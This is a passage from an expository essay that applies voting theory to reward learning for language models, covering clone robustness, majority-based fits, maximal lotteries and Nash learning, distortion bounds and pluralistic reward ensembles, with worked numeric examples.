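The theorems show that violations are possible, but not how common they are. The elections provide some evidence. With all 768 features, the linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed about one unanimous pair in 45, and with 25 features about one in seven. Not all of these reversals are failures of the kind in the six-response example, because with real people there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference. But the penalised version reversed only 0.44% of unanimous pairs in the main test, so most of the reversals there were avoidable.

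Hollender and Kraiczy point out that complete agreement becomes less likely as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator independently has a 95% chance of preferring the better response, five will all prefer it 77% of the time, but 100 will do so less than 1% of the time. Pareto optimality then applies to almost no pairs, so a reward model can hardly violate it.

Pareto optimality applies only when voters are unanimous, which is a limit of the axiom more than a defence of the fitted model. Suppose 300 people vote on the six responses, 200 with the first ballot and 100 with the second. If three of the 200 reverse only their ranking of c and c′, 99% of voters still prefer c′. The axiom no longer applies, but the fit still scores c higher, because the three changed votes slightly strengthen the evidence for c. Someone who objects to overruling 100% of voters would probably also object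 to overruling 99%.

A stronger objection is that the features are not usually fixed. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features of c and c′ can change until the model separates them. A network flexible enough to give every response in the data its own score would behave like a model with free scores, which respects unanimous preferences on those responses. The results for small neural networks only partly answer this objection, because they allow a hidden layer to learn new features but keep its size fixed while the number of responses grows. It is unclear whether a large network is closer to this case or to a model with free scores. Even a network that fits its training data perfectly is not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences on responses outside that data, which are most of the responses it will score.

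The size of the error matters too. In the six-response example, c leads c′ by only 0.04. If a chatbot initially gave the two equally often, training with β = 10 would make it choose c over c′ 59% of the time. That shift is in the wrong direction, but the two responses were nearly identical. Such an error would do most harm where a small change in the features means a large change in what people care about, such as a single wrong digit in a dosage.

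### Principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy reply to the objection about unanimity mainly by changing who the voters are. In constitutional AI, a language model judges which of two responses better follows each written principle. If we treat each principle as a voter, there may be only three voters, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They will often agree, and a violation is then easy to recognise because the reward model gives a higher score to the response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

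The other assumptions are also more plausible for principles than for people. There is some evidence that language models represent certain concepts as directions in their features, so a single principle might correspond to one set of weights, whereas a person's taste is unlikely to be a weighted sum of those features. Balanced data is also easier to obtain, because developers can choose which pairs to compare and have a model judge each pair by every principle at little cost. The six-response example needs only two distinct ballots, so it already covers the case of two principles where one counts twice as much as the other.

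The case for each axiom is different, however, when it applies to principles instead of people. Among people, Pareto optimality expresses respect for a consensus. Principles aren't owed that respect, so the axiom has to be justified on the grounds that a response which is better by every relevant standard is better overall. This argument works only if the list of principles covers every relevant standard. If the principles don't mention length, a developer could reasonably prefer a short response to a very long one that is slightly more helpful, honest and harmless.

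Pairwise majority consistency loses most of its appeal when the voters are principles. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each have one vote, the first two can outvote the third, and an accurate, useful answer about making a weapon would have to score above a refusal. Giving harmlessness more votes than the other two combined would prevent that, but harmlessness would then decide every comparison, however small the difference in harm. Few developers would want either result, so the fitted model's failure to satisfy this axiom is not much of an objection to it here.

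## Which rules satisfy the axioms that reward learning breaks?

Leximax Copeland repairs failures that arise when a reward model calculates scores from features. Even with free scores, a Bradley-Terry model can still rank a Condorcet winner second, and its ranking can change when developers add a near-copy of an existing response. To fix these problems, researchers have proposed changing how much each response counts, recording only majorities, or replacing scores with a lottery.

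### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose five annotators compare two answers to someone who wants feedback on a story. Three prefer a, which is blunt, and two prefer b, which is gentle. The fitted model scores a higher by 0.41. Developers then add c, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of b. Three annotators rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so everyone prefers b to c. These rankings match the five residents' ballots, and the fitted model now puts b first, 0.31 above a. Adding the paraphrase reversed the model's order of a and b, although no annotator changed their mind about those two answers.

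In voting theory, alternatives are *clones* if no voter ranks anything else between them. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced the axiom *independence of clones* in 1987. It requires that adding or removing clones never changes whether a clone wins or which non-clone wins. Borda violates it because the paraphrase gives b an opponent that it always beats.

Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common in AI training, because a language model often produces many slightly different versions of the same answer. The number of versions in the data depends on both how developers sampled the responses and what people want.

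Real annotators would probably split about evenly between two nearly identical answers. With an even split between b and c, a would stay first in the example above. But *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the problem returns with three distinct answers. In its example, 40% of annotators tend to rank the answers a > b > c, 30% c > a > b, and 30% b > c > a. Their choices are slightly noisy. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Each answer's Borda score, shown in the table, is the sum of its winning percentages.

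| Answer | Total against the other two | Total after adding an exact copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 109 | 154 |
| b | 100 | 164 |
| c | 91 | 141 |

Copying the lowest-scoring answer moves b from second place to first, because b does well against c and now gets credit for it twice.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one barely changes the scores. More precisely, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two receive scores within δ of each other and no existing score moves by more than δ. The definition assumes that the data show the exact share of annotators who prefer each response. With less data, comparisons involving a near-duplicate provide new evidence, so the scores should change.

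### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

Procaccia and colleagues address this by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Developers turn each response into a point in space, using a model that places similar texts near each other. The weight w(y) of a response y is the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data.

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If developers add a response at (0.9, 1), the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The new response and its neighbour at (1, 1) share the remaining 0.42.

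The weighted loss multiplies each pair's usual contribution by w(y) × w(z), the weights of its two responses. It also scales each response's share of the penalty on large scores by that response's weight. The fitted scores rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight. Adding an exact copy of a response c splits c's weight equally between the two, so together they count as much as c did alone, and the ranking stays the same. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is also robust to approximate clones if each annotator's opinion changes gradually with the distance between responses. If the responses already cover the space evenly, the weighted and standard methods give the same scores.

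Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-duplicates to the data, the topic that the standard method scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's average scores for the three topics stayed about the same. The problem can therefore occur with ordinary text and a neural network, but the researchers say the test is not evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

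The guarantee depends on how developers measure distance. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they do have to specify when two responses count as close. Two prescriptions that differ by one digit may count as close, although a doctor would judge them very differently. The weights can also be too large, because a response that nothing else resembles gets a large weight even if it is gibberish.

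Weighting also doesn't make the model follow majorities. On the five ballots, as with uneven sampling, a comes first only if c's weight is below one fifth. If a represents half of the space and b and c a quarter each, b still comes first. The theorem assumes that opinion changes gradually, so it doesn't cover this case, in which everyone prefers one of two nearly identical responses to the other.

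### One annotator for each comparison

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating so many axioms, because developers usually ask only one annotator about each pair. On such data, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and *Condorcet consistency*, which requires a rule to rank a Condorcet winner first. This holds even if some recorded choices form cycles.

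This is a good reply to the objection that the fitting procedure mishandles the data. It is a weaker defence of the outcome, because each "majority" is one person, whose choice may differ from what most people prefer.

A response's expected number of recorded wins is its Borda score in the whole population, which is the sum of the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the other responses. In the park example, this is 1.4 for the garden and 1.2 for the pitch. When there are many responses, the luck in individual comparisons mostly cancels out, and the fitted ranking approaches the population's Borda ranking. RLHF can therefore satisfy the axiom on the recorded choices and still put the population's Condorcet winner second. The reason RLHF performs well may simply be that annotators largely agree on many tasks.

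When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend changing the loss to count only the majority's choice. The fitted ranking is then the Copeland ranking, which satisfies both axioms.

This requires enough annotators to identify the majority. By the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's jury theorem, that can take about a hundred when the population splits 60 to 40, and far more when it is nearly tied. Collecting that many judgements on every pair would be expensive.

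Copeland is also sensitive to clones. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, each answer wins one majority contest, so all three tie. After developers add a copy of c, b wins two contests, more than any other answer, so it comes first even though most annotators prefer a to b.

### How often majorities form a cycle

No set of scores can agree with every majority in a cycle, so changing the loss cannot fully solve this problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. But with three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%, so adding annotators alone cannot make one almost certain. Xiao and colleagues instead describe the result as showing that even three annotators are almost certain to produce a cycle as the number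 of *responses* grows.

A chatbot can answer most prompts in an enormous number of ways, so some cycles are likely wherever annotators' tastes vary. Many of these cycles may not matter, because a cycle among poor responses is harmless if a good response beats them all.

### Choosing by lottery

If the majorities at the top form a cycle, a rule can choose among the responses at random. This suits a language model, which already gives each possible response a probability.

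Let m(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y, minus the share who prefer y to x. Suppose two players each choose a response, and the player who chose x wins m(x, y) points from the player who chose y. A *maximal lottery* is a way of choosing at random that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every such game has one.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 65% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. The margins are then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a player chooses the three responses with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c), the average result depends on the opponent's choice:

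- against a, it is 0.4 p(c) − 0.2 p(b);
- against b, it is 0.2 p(a) − 0.3 p(c);
- against c, it is 0.3 p(b) − 0.4 p(a).

In a maximal lottery, none of the three can be negative. They are all zero when p(b) = 2p(c) and p(a) = 1.5p(c). Since the probabilities add up to 1, p(a) = 1/3, p(b) = 4/9 and p(c) = 2/9. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response b gets the highest probability because the only response that beats it, a, loses to c by the largest margin.

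The maximal lottery gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the park example, it always chooses the pitch, whether or not the dog run is an option. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't distort the result either. The table compares the rules on Procaccia and colleagues' example, assuming for the weighted fit that a, b and c each represent a third of the space.

| Rule | Result with a, b and c | Result after adding a copy of c |
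|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry fit | a first | b first |
| Weighted fit | a first | a first |
| Fit to majority choices | Three-way tie | b first |
| Maximal lottery | a 42%, b 15%, c 42% | a 42%, b 15%, c and its copy 42% together |

Maximal lotteries also have an axiomatic justification. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt about rules that combine people's preferences over lotteries. Under some assumptions about those preferences, only one rule satisfies anonymity and versions of Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives. That rule ranks the maximal lottery first. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because Brandl and Brandt restrict voters' preferences and allow cycles in the collective preference.

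Lotteries also avoid the conflict between reinforcement and electing the Condorcet winner. With the nine ballots from the two sides of the park, the northern residents' lottery gives each alternative a probability of one third, while the southern residents' lottery always chooses a. The two sides have no lottery in common, so reinforcement allows the combined electorate to choose c, its Condorcet winner.

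### Training a model towards the lottery

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model to play this game. Developers fit a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because the model looks at both responses together, its predictions can contain cycles. The language model then learns to produce responses that do as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

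maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

Here π and π′ are two ways of assigning probabilities to responses, and P(π over π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from π to one from π′. This chance is one half plus half the average margin, so maximising one also maximises the other. For a single prompt with a finite number of responses, the solution is therefore a maximal lottery. The "Nash" in the method's name refers to the game's *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

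*Jackpot!* shows that the result still holds when some people are indifferent, as long as those people choose between the two responses at random. Indifferent annotators may tend to pick the response they see first, so developers should vary which one appears first.

Developers cannot list every response, so they approximate the equilibrium through self-play. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the language model writes several responses to a prompt. Each response's reward is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. The developers train the model on these rewards, repeat the process many times, and average the resulting models.

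These rewards are Borda scores, but the mix of options each one is compared with changes as the model learns. Suppose the chatbot starts by recommending the pitch, the garden and the dog run equally often. The garden gets the highest reward, because everyone prefers it to the dog run. That advantage shrinks as training makes the chatbot recommend the dog run less often. Once the dog run makes up less than a fifth of the recommendations, the pitch gets the highest reward. Standard RLHF never makes this correction, because its scores stay fixed while the chatbot changes.

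### An experiment with three colours

*Jackpot!* tested this on Gemma 2, a small language model from Google with about two billion parameters. The only prompt was a request for the model's favourite colour. For each test, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a simulated voter, and recording which colour the voter preferred. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with the self-play method, both without a penalty for drifting from the original model.

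| Simulated voters | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | One arbitrary colour, green in the reported run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first row has the same pattern as the residents' ballots, with blue in place of the pitch. The results match the theory. In particular, removing green changes the outcome of RLHF but not of self-play.

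However, the test was easy for self-play. The researchers calculated rewards directly from the percentages in the data, so self-play didn't need a preference model that could generalise to new responses. They also made a tenth of each training batch an even mix of the three colours, which kept the model from ignoring any of them. A real chatbot would have to find good responses among countless possible texts, using predictions that are sometimes wrong.

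*Jackpot!* also cites two earlier studies on writing summaries, in which Nash learning or a related method did better than a standard baseline. A language model judged the summaries in both. The studies are some evidence that the approach can work on ordinary text, but little evidence of how it treats people who disagree.

### When the majority takes everything

A maximal lottery uses chance only if there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one response to every other, the lottery always picks it, and the other 49% get none of what they want. In the town with ten small parks, the same three residents would get their pitch every time.

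People who like lotteries because they give everyone a chance may prefer *random dictatorship*, which picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite. It would choose the pitch 60% of the time and the garden 40%. *Jackpot!* suggests that a language model is already somewhat like this before any feedback, except that people who wrote more of its training text have more influence. However, it ignores compromises. If half of a group love blunt criticism, half love pure praise, and everyone is happy with frank but kind criticism, random dictatorship never chooses the compromise.

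Xiao and colleagues also argue that axioms about winners and rankings are not enough for models that produce a range of responses. They propose adding a criterion called *group preference matching*, which concerns fairness between subgroups, and prove that RLHF fails it.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which leaves some probability for the response the minority prefers. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two responses that the model initially gave equally often. In Nash learning, the majority's response gets 73% of the probability with a penalty of strength 0.1, and 99% with a penalty of 0.02. The minority's share therefore depends on the model's original behaviour and on a training setting that developers may have chosen for other reasons.

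### Small changes and chance

Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate clones can change them, however close the approximation. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so the lottery always chooses a. Developers then add a very slightly better paraphrase of b, which 50.1% of people prefer to a and to b. The lottery now always chooses the paraphrase. This is defensible because a majority prefers the paraphrase, but a tiny change in wording has completely changed what the chatbot says, while the fitted Bradley-Terry scores would move by less than 0.01.

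Some people may also object to letting chance decide, because two users who ask the same question could get opposite advice for reasons unrelated to their situations. Language models usually choose their words partly at random already, and few people would mind if their neighbour got a different poem. Randomness is harder to accept in medical or legal advice.

In a cycle, most people would also prefer some other response to the one the lottery picks. In the example with margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the lottery picks response a one third of the time, although 70% of people prefer c to a. But whichever response was chosen, a majority would prefer another, so it may be reasonable to choose by lottery when people want different things. It would be a mistake when doctors are comparing treatments, because a hospital that drew lots would sometimes give patients a treatment that the evidence suggests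 is less likely to cure them.

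## What do axioms about rankings leave out?

A maximal lottery always picks a response that 51% of people prefer to every other, even if they barely prefer it and the other 49% hate it. The axioms that support the lottery only concern how people rank the responses, so this choice doesn't violate them.

### Strength of preference

Suppose developers are considering replacing a chatbot's response x with a new response y. In one population, everyone is indifferent between the two. In another, y makes 60% of people better off by 1.5 units and 40% worse off by 3.72 units. Each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with their own scores.

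The indifferent people pick y half the time. In the second population, the people who gain pick y 82% of the time and the people who lose pick it 2% of the time, so y gets 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 50% of the votes. The comparisons look the same in both populations, although the change would leave people in the second 0.59 units worse off on average. If 60% lost 1.5 units and 40% gained 3.72, the vote would again be even, but people would gain 0.59 units on average.

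This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A loss of 1.5 units lowers the chance that someone picks y by 32 percentage points, from 50% to 18%. A further loss of 2.22 units lowers it by only 16 points, from 18% to 2%. Strong preferences therefore affect the vote less than they should given their size. Halpern and colleagues explain that the vote is a reliable guide to the average gain only if the chance of picking y increases linearly with the gain. Adding more annotators would only make the estimate of the 50% more precise.

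If everyone shared the same scores, as the usual fitting procedure assumes, an even split would mean that the responses were equally good. When people differ, it may not. No axiom about the recorded comparisons can fix this, because any rule that uses only those comparisons has to treat all three populations alike.

Arrow's defenders can reply that he left out strength of preference on purpose, because it is hard to compare between people and easy to exaggerate. Those are good reasons to distrust a particular measurement of strength, but they don't make strength irrelevant. Developers can also collect more information. Even asking each person the same question twice would help, because indifferent people would often contradict themselves. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical work in which two comparisons per annotator, or a choice of the best of three responses, is enough to work out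 which kinds of preferences exist in a population and how common they are. How long people take to choose may also give some indication of strength.

With that information, developers could pursue goals other than the highest average. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first response (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). Developers can't work out which response has higher Nash welfare from a single comparison by each person.

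### How much welfare can a rule lose?

A rule that uses only comparisons will sometimes fail to select the response with the highest average welfare. Its *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average to the average the rule achieves, so a perfect rule has a distortion of 1. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the distortion of the rules used in AI training.

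They assume that each person values every response somewhere between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−h(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is that person's utility and h is a sharpness that everyone shares. When h is 5, someone who values two responses at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the better one 62% of the time. Developers have as many comparisons as they want.

If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

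D = (h/2) × (1 + e⁻ʰ) / (1 − e⁻ʰ),

which is close to h/2 when h is large. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly D. The Bradley-Terry fit, which selects the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most D². As h grows, its distortion is at least about h, or twice the best possible.

| Sharpness h | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for the Bradley-Terry fit |
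|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because someone who always picks the response they prefer doesn't reveal how much they prefer it.

An example with h = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 9.2% of people value one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 90.8% value that response at 0 and the rest at 0.04. Every pair of responses then splits 50 to 50. The special response is worth 0.092 on average and each of the others 0.036, so it is about 2.5 times as good. But the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others, so if there are hundreds of responses, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

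If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate rule could look for the minority who consistently favour one response. But the same limit applies to any rule that gives a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses to every other, no more than an equal share of the probability. A slight change to the example makes the best response lose narrowly to all the others. In that case, any such rule achieves less than half of the attainable welfare, even though refusing to favour a Condorcet loser sounds like an obvious requirement.

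The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Take h = 5 again.

1. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any opponent, including the best response.
2. The logistic curve is steepest at a tie. Each unit of utility from the lottery's response therefore raises its chance of winning by at most h/4, or 1.25.
3. Each unit of utility from the opponent lowers that chance by at least 0.493, the drop from an even chance to the chance of preferring a response worth 0 to one worth 1.
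4. So 1.25 times the lottery's average utility must be at least 0.493 times that of the best response. The ratio of the two averages is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53.

The Borda winner has to do well against the pool as a whole, but not necessarily against the best response. The proof for Borda compares both the winner and the best response with the pool, and it loses the factor of 2.53 in each comparison.

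These results assume no limit on how far training can move the model from its original behaviour, but in practice developers set one. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning, the version of maximal lotteries for language models, keeps its guarantee under such a limit when compared with the best behaviour the limit allows. RLHF does not keep its guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with h.

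For instance, suppose h is 10 and all but one person in 5,000 value response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The remaining person values b at 1 and the others at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because of that one person. If almost all the comparisons involve c, b gets a higher fitted score than a. If the original model also almost never produces c, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training moves the model from a to b, which is worth 500 times less on average. This requires c to appear in the comparisons tens of thousands of times more often than a or b, so the example shows what can go wrong rather than what is likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the same model that training starts from.

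Judging rules by their worst cases can also lead to strange recommendations. Older work on distortion assumes that people always choose what they prefer, however small the difference. Under that assumption, Borda and every rule that elects Condorcet winners have infinite distortion, and plurality is the best rule that doesn't use chance. Few voting theorists would recommend plurality. Gölz and colleagues consider this a major drawback of the older framework, and see modeling choices as noisy as a way to make distortion a more practical guide.

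### Adding up utilities

Distortion is defined with the average of people's utilities as the goal. The best-known argument for adding utilities is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. This theorem is itself axiomatic, but its axioms concern gambles as well as outcomes that are certain. Suppose that every person ranks gambles by expected utility, society does too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

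A coin toss gives either Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, or the reverse. Each has an expected utility of one half, so both are indifferent between the toss and getting one half each for certain. Society must therefore be indifferent too. It values the toss at the average of the two unequal outcomes, so it can't value the equal outcome above that average, and the axioms therefore rule out a preference for equality.

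Many people think the fairness of the procedure should count. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if Ann and Bob have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to Ann. Someone who ranks gambles by expected utility can't agree, because a gamble between two equally good outcomes is then as good as either of them. The same disagreement arises over drawing lots for a kidney.

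Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, so we still need a way to compare one person's utility numbers with another's. Sen objected that numbers that merely represent someone's choices need not measure how well that person's life is going.

Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone chooses with the same sharpness. An annotator who clicks carelessly then looks like someone with mild preferences, and so counts for less. The ratios also depend on where zero is. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the 9.2% minority would reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.05 without changing anyone's choices.

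A rough comparison may still be better than none. In the college example, a wealthy customer who has to skip a sentence about the Pell Grant very likely loses less than a student who never hears of it and can't afford to go. Someone who refuses to compare these losses can only count how many people prefer each option, which here favors the wealthy customers.

### How training differs from an election

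Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a fixed group of voters who rank them all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that neither assumption fits AI training. The possible prompts and responses are endless, each annotator judges a tiny sample of them, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the system. Training must also produce a function that can score responses nobody has judged, whereas an election only needs to pick a winner.

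For these reasons, Dai and Fleisig treat axioms as one of three ways to evaluate a reward model, alongside distortion and how well the model generalises to new cases. Some axioms matter less in this setting. A ban on ties has no clear equivalent when the result is a set of scores, and strategic voting is a less pressing concern when there are so many alternatives. Other axioms, such as unanimity, can be restated. Dai and Fleisig's version requires that if everyone in the population would score one response above another by more than some margin, the reward model does too, even if the responses are new and most of the people were never asked.

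Restating an axiom can change its meaning, however. Their version of Condorcet consistency requires a response to score higher if its average score across the population is higher by more than the margin. This is a condition on average welfare, although they describe it as capturing majority preference. If 60% of people gain 1.5 units from y rather than x and 40% lose 3.72, most people prefer y, but the axiom requires x to score higher.

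Axioms can also account for sampling. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that use only a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues. For yes-or-no issues, following the majority in a large enough sample comes close to the greatest possible agreement with the whole population. The sample must be larger if the collective answers can vary in more complicated ways across issues. With three or more options per issue, probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions conflict with one another, so sampling does not avoid the impossibility in his theorem.

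### Norms that aren't about rules

People often care about a decision in ways that standard axioms can't express. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) describes a decision as a combination of the ballots, the rule and the outcome, and allows an axiom to be any division of these combinations into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An axiom can then be a quorum requirement, which concerns only the ballots, or a requirement that the winner belong to a certain party, which concerns only the outcome. It can also express self-interest, such as a researcher accepting any rule for choosing a conference's best paper if their own paper wins, but only plurality otherwise.

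The extra freedom leads to what Abramowitz and Mattei call the *Decision-Evaluation Paradox*. Suppose a club decides that it should use unanimity rule if Carl votes and majority rule if he doesn't. Anyone who follows this instruction is using a third rule, which matches unanimity rule in some cases and majority rule in others. Taken literally, the instruction permits only the first two rules, so anyone who follows it also violates it every time.

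Most club members would probably be happy with the third rule and regard the paradox as a quibble. The paradox matters more when someone has to explain a decision. One well-known rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda. Suppose there is no Condorcet winner, and an official tells a firm supporter of Borda that the Borda rule decided the result. The supporter has no complaint if they only wanted the Borda winner to win this time, but the official has misled them if they wanted Borda to apply whatever the ballots were.

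Another complaint about axioms is that a rule either satisfies them or doesn't. Language models are too complex and random for anyone to guarantee that they will never violate an axiom. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose counting how often a system does so. For example, to test whether stating their preferences ever hurts people, developers could run the system with and without each person's input and record how often the person does worse by taking part. They could also check whether everyone would have preferred the answer the system gives when it ignores them all. The Habermas Machine results were a measurement of this kind, giving the share of unanimous judgements that each method reversed.

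Counting violations makes axioms usable for real systems, but the count depends on which cases developers test. Every violation also counts equally unless someone decides which are worse, which again requires judging how much they matter to people. Some axioms are too easy to satisfy. Bachmann and colleagues note that a system that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity perfectly, because it treats everyone equally.

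They also suggest measuring fairness over a series of decisions. By a proportional standard, a group with 40% of the people should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. The two garden supporters in the town with ten small parks could appeal to this standard.

### Several reward functions instead of one

All of these standards assume that everyone must get the same answer. A chatbot can give different answers to different people, so developers might not need to resolve every disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose fitting several weighted reward functions. This *ensemble* is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

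Two reward functions are enough to represent the five residents' ballots. One has a weight of 60% and ranks the pitch first, then the garden, then the dog run. The other has a weight of 40% and ranks the garden first, then the dog run, then the pitch. Together they reproduce all three vote shares exactly, whereas the single Bradley-Terry fit matched none of them.

Representing a large population doesn't take many more reward models. If developers could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the ensemble's vote shares would typically be within 10 percentage points of the true ones, for the same reason that a small opinion poll gives a rough picture of a whole country. But developers can't observe anyone's complete preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one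 reward model at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining errors, adjust the weights, and repeat.

The experiments used four datasets, one of which had scores from other models in place of human annotators. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The comparison was with a reward function that sides with the majority on every pair and so predicts a vote of 100 to 0. The Bradley-Terry formula can predict a 60 to 40 vote, so it might have come closer.

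Once developers have trained a version of the chatbot on each reward function, the system can use this ensemble in three ways. It can collect answers from all the versions and either show them side by side or combine them into one statement. It can choose the version that best fits the user's request. Or it can pick a version at random, with probabilities set by the weights, which resembles random dictatorship and keeps creative writing varied.

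The method works best when the disagreement is about taste. If 60% of doctors are right about a treatment and 40% have learned from a misleading textbook, a calibrated ensemble gives 40% of its weight to the textbook's mistake. Picking a version at random would then give many patients the wrong advice.

Calibration has other limits even when nobody is mistaken. It preserves how many people prefer each response but not how strongly. Different ensembles can match the same comparisons, because pairwise votes don't determine how many people rank each response first. Picking a version at random could therefore produce a given response half the time or never, depending on which ensemble developers fit. An ensemble's reward functions also may not correspond to real groups of people.

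An ensemble might include a reward function that most people find repugnant. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the reward functions that disagree most with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. But this method filters out unusual views whether or not they are harmful, so it could also remove the views of a small persecuted group that disagrees with almost everyone.

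### Decisions that still need a shared answer

Personalisation goes further and gives each user their own reward function. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a separate model, so developers usually describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on a common set of reward functions, and estimate those numbers from a handful of choices. Where this works, it removes the need to aggregate. Writers who want blunt criticism can get it while those who find it crushing are spared, and low-income students can hear about the Pell Grant. Personalisation can also entrench people's existing opinions, so some researchers want to limit it.

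Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that developers can personalise from judgements that have to apply to all users. The five residents can each have a chatbot that shares their enthusiasm for football or gardens, but they have to share one park. A chatbot's policy on helping with weapons affects people who never use it, so users can't each choose their own policy. Facts don't vary with the user either, so a patient's preference for a higher dose doesn't make that dose safe.

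Personalisation also creates new shared decisions. Someone has to choose the default for people who have expressed no preference, set limits on what users can change, and decide which views an ensemble may include. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer, or even a refusal, may be safer than an answer that reflects the population's opinions.

The first collective choice that Bachmann and colleagues list is whether anyone should build and deploy an AI system for a given purpose at all. People might approve a hiring system, for instance, only if its measured bias stays below some threshold. If they disagree about the threshold, taking the median of their proposals limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating, as it did for the library's closing time. They may also disagree about which kinds of bias to measure. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on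 choosing the measures and thresholds together in a way that is fair to everyone.

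## How can error be told from a difference of values in feedback data?

Developers who mistake a difference of values for error override people who had a claim to be heard, and those who make the opposite mistake preserve annotators' errors. The choice between the statistical and axiomatic approaches is therefore partly an empirical question, because it depends on how much of each the comparisons contain. The usual way of collecting comparisons discards most of the evidence that could answer it.

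### What one comparison per annotator leaves out

The table shows four populations of 1,000 annotators that would split evenly if each annotator compared responses x and y once. The populations differ only in how their annotators would answer if developers asked them again or let them say they had no preference.

| Annotators | Two different people disagree | One person reverses when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
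|---|---|---|---|
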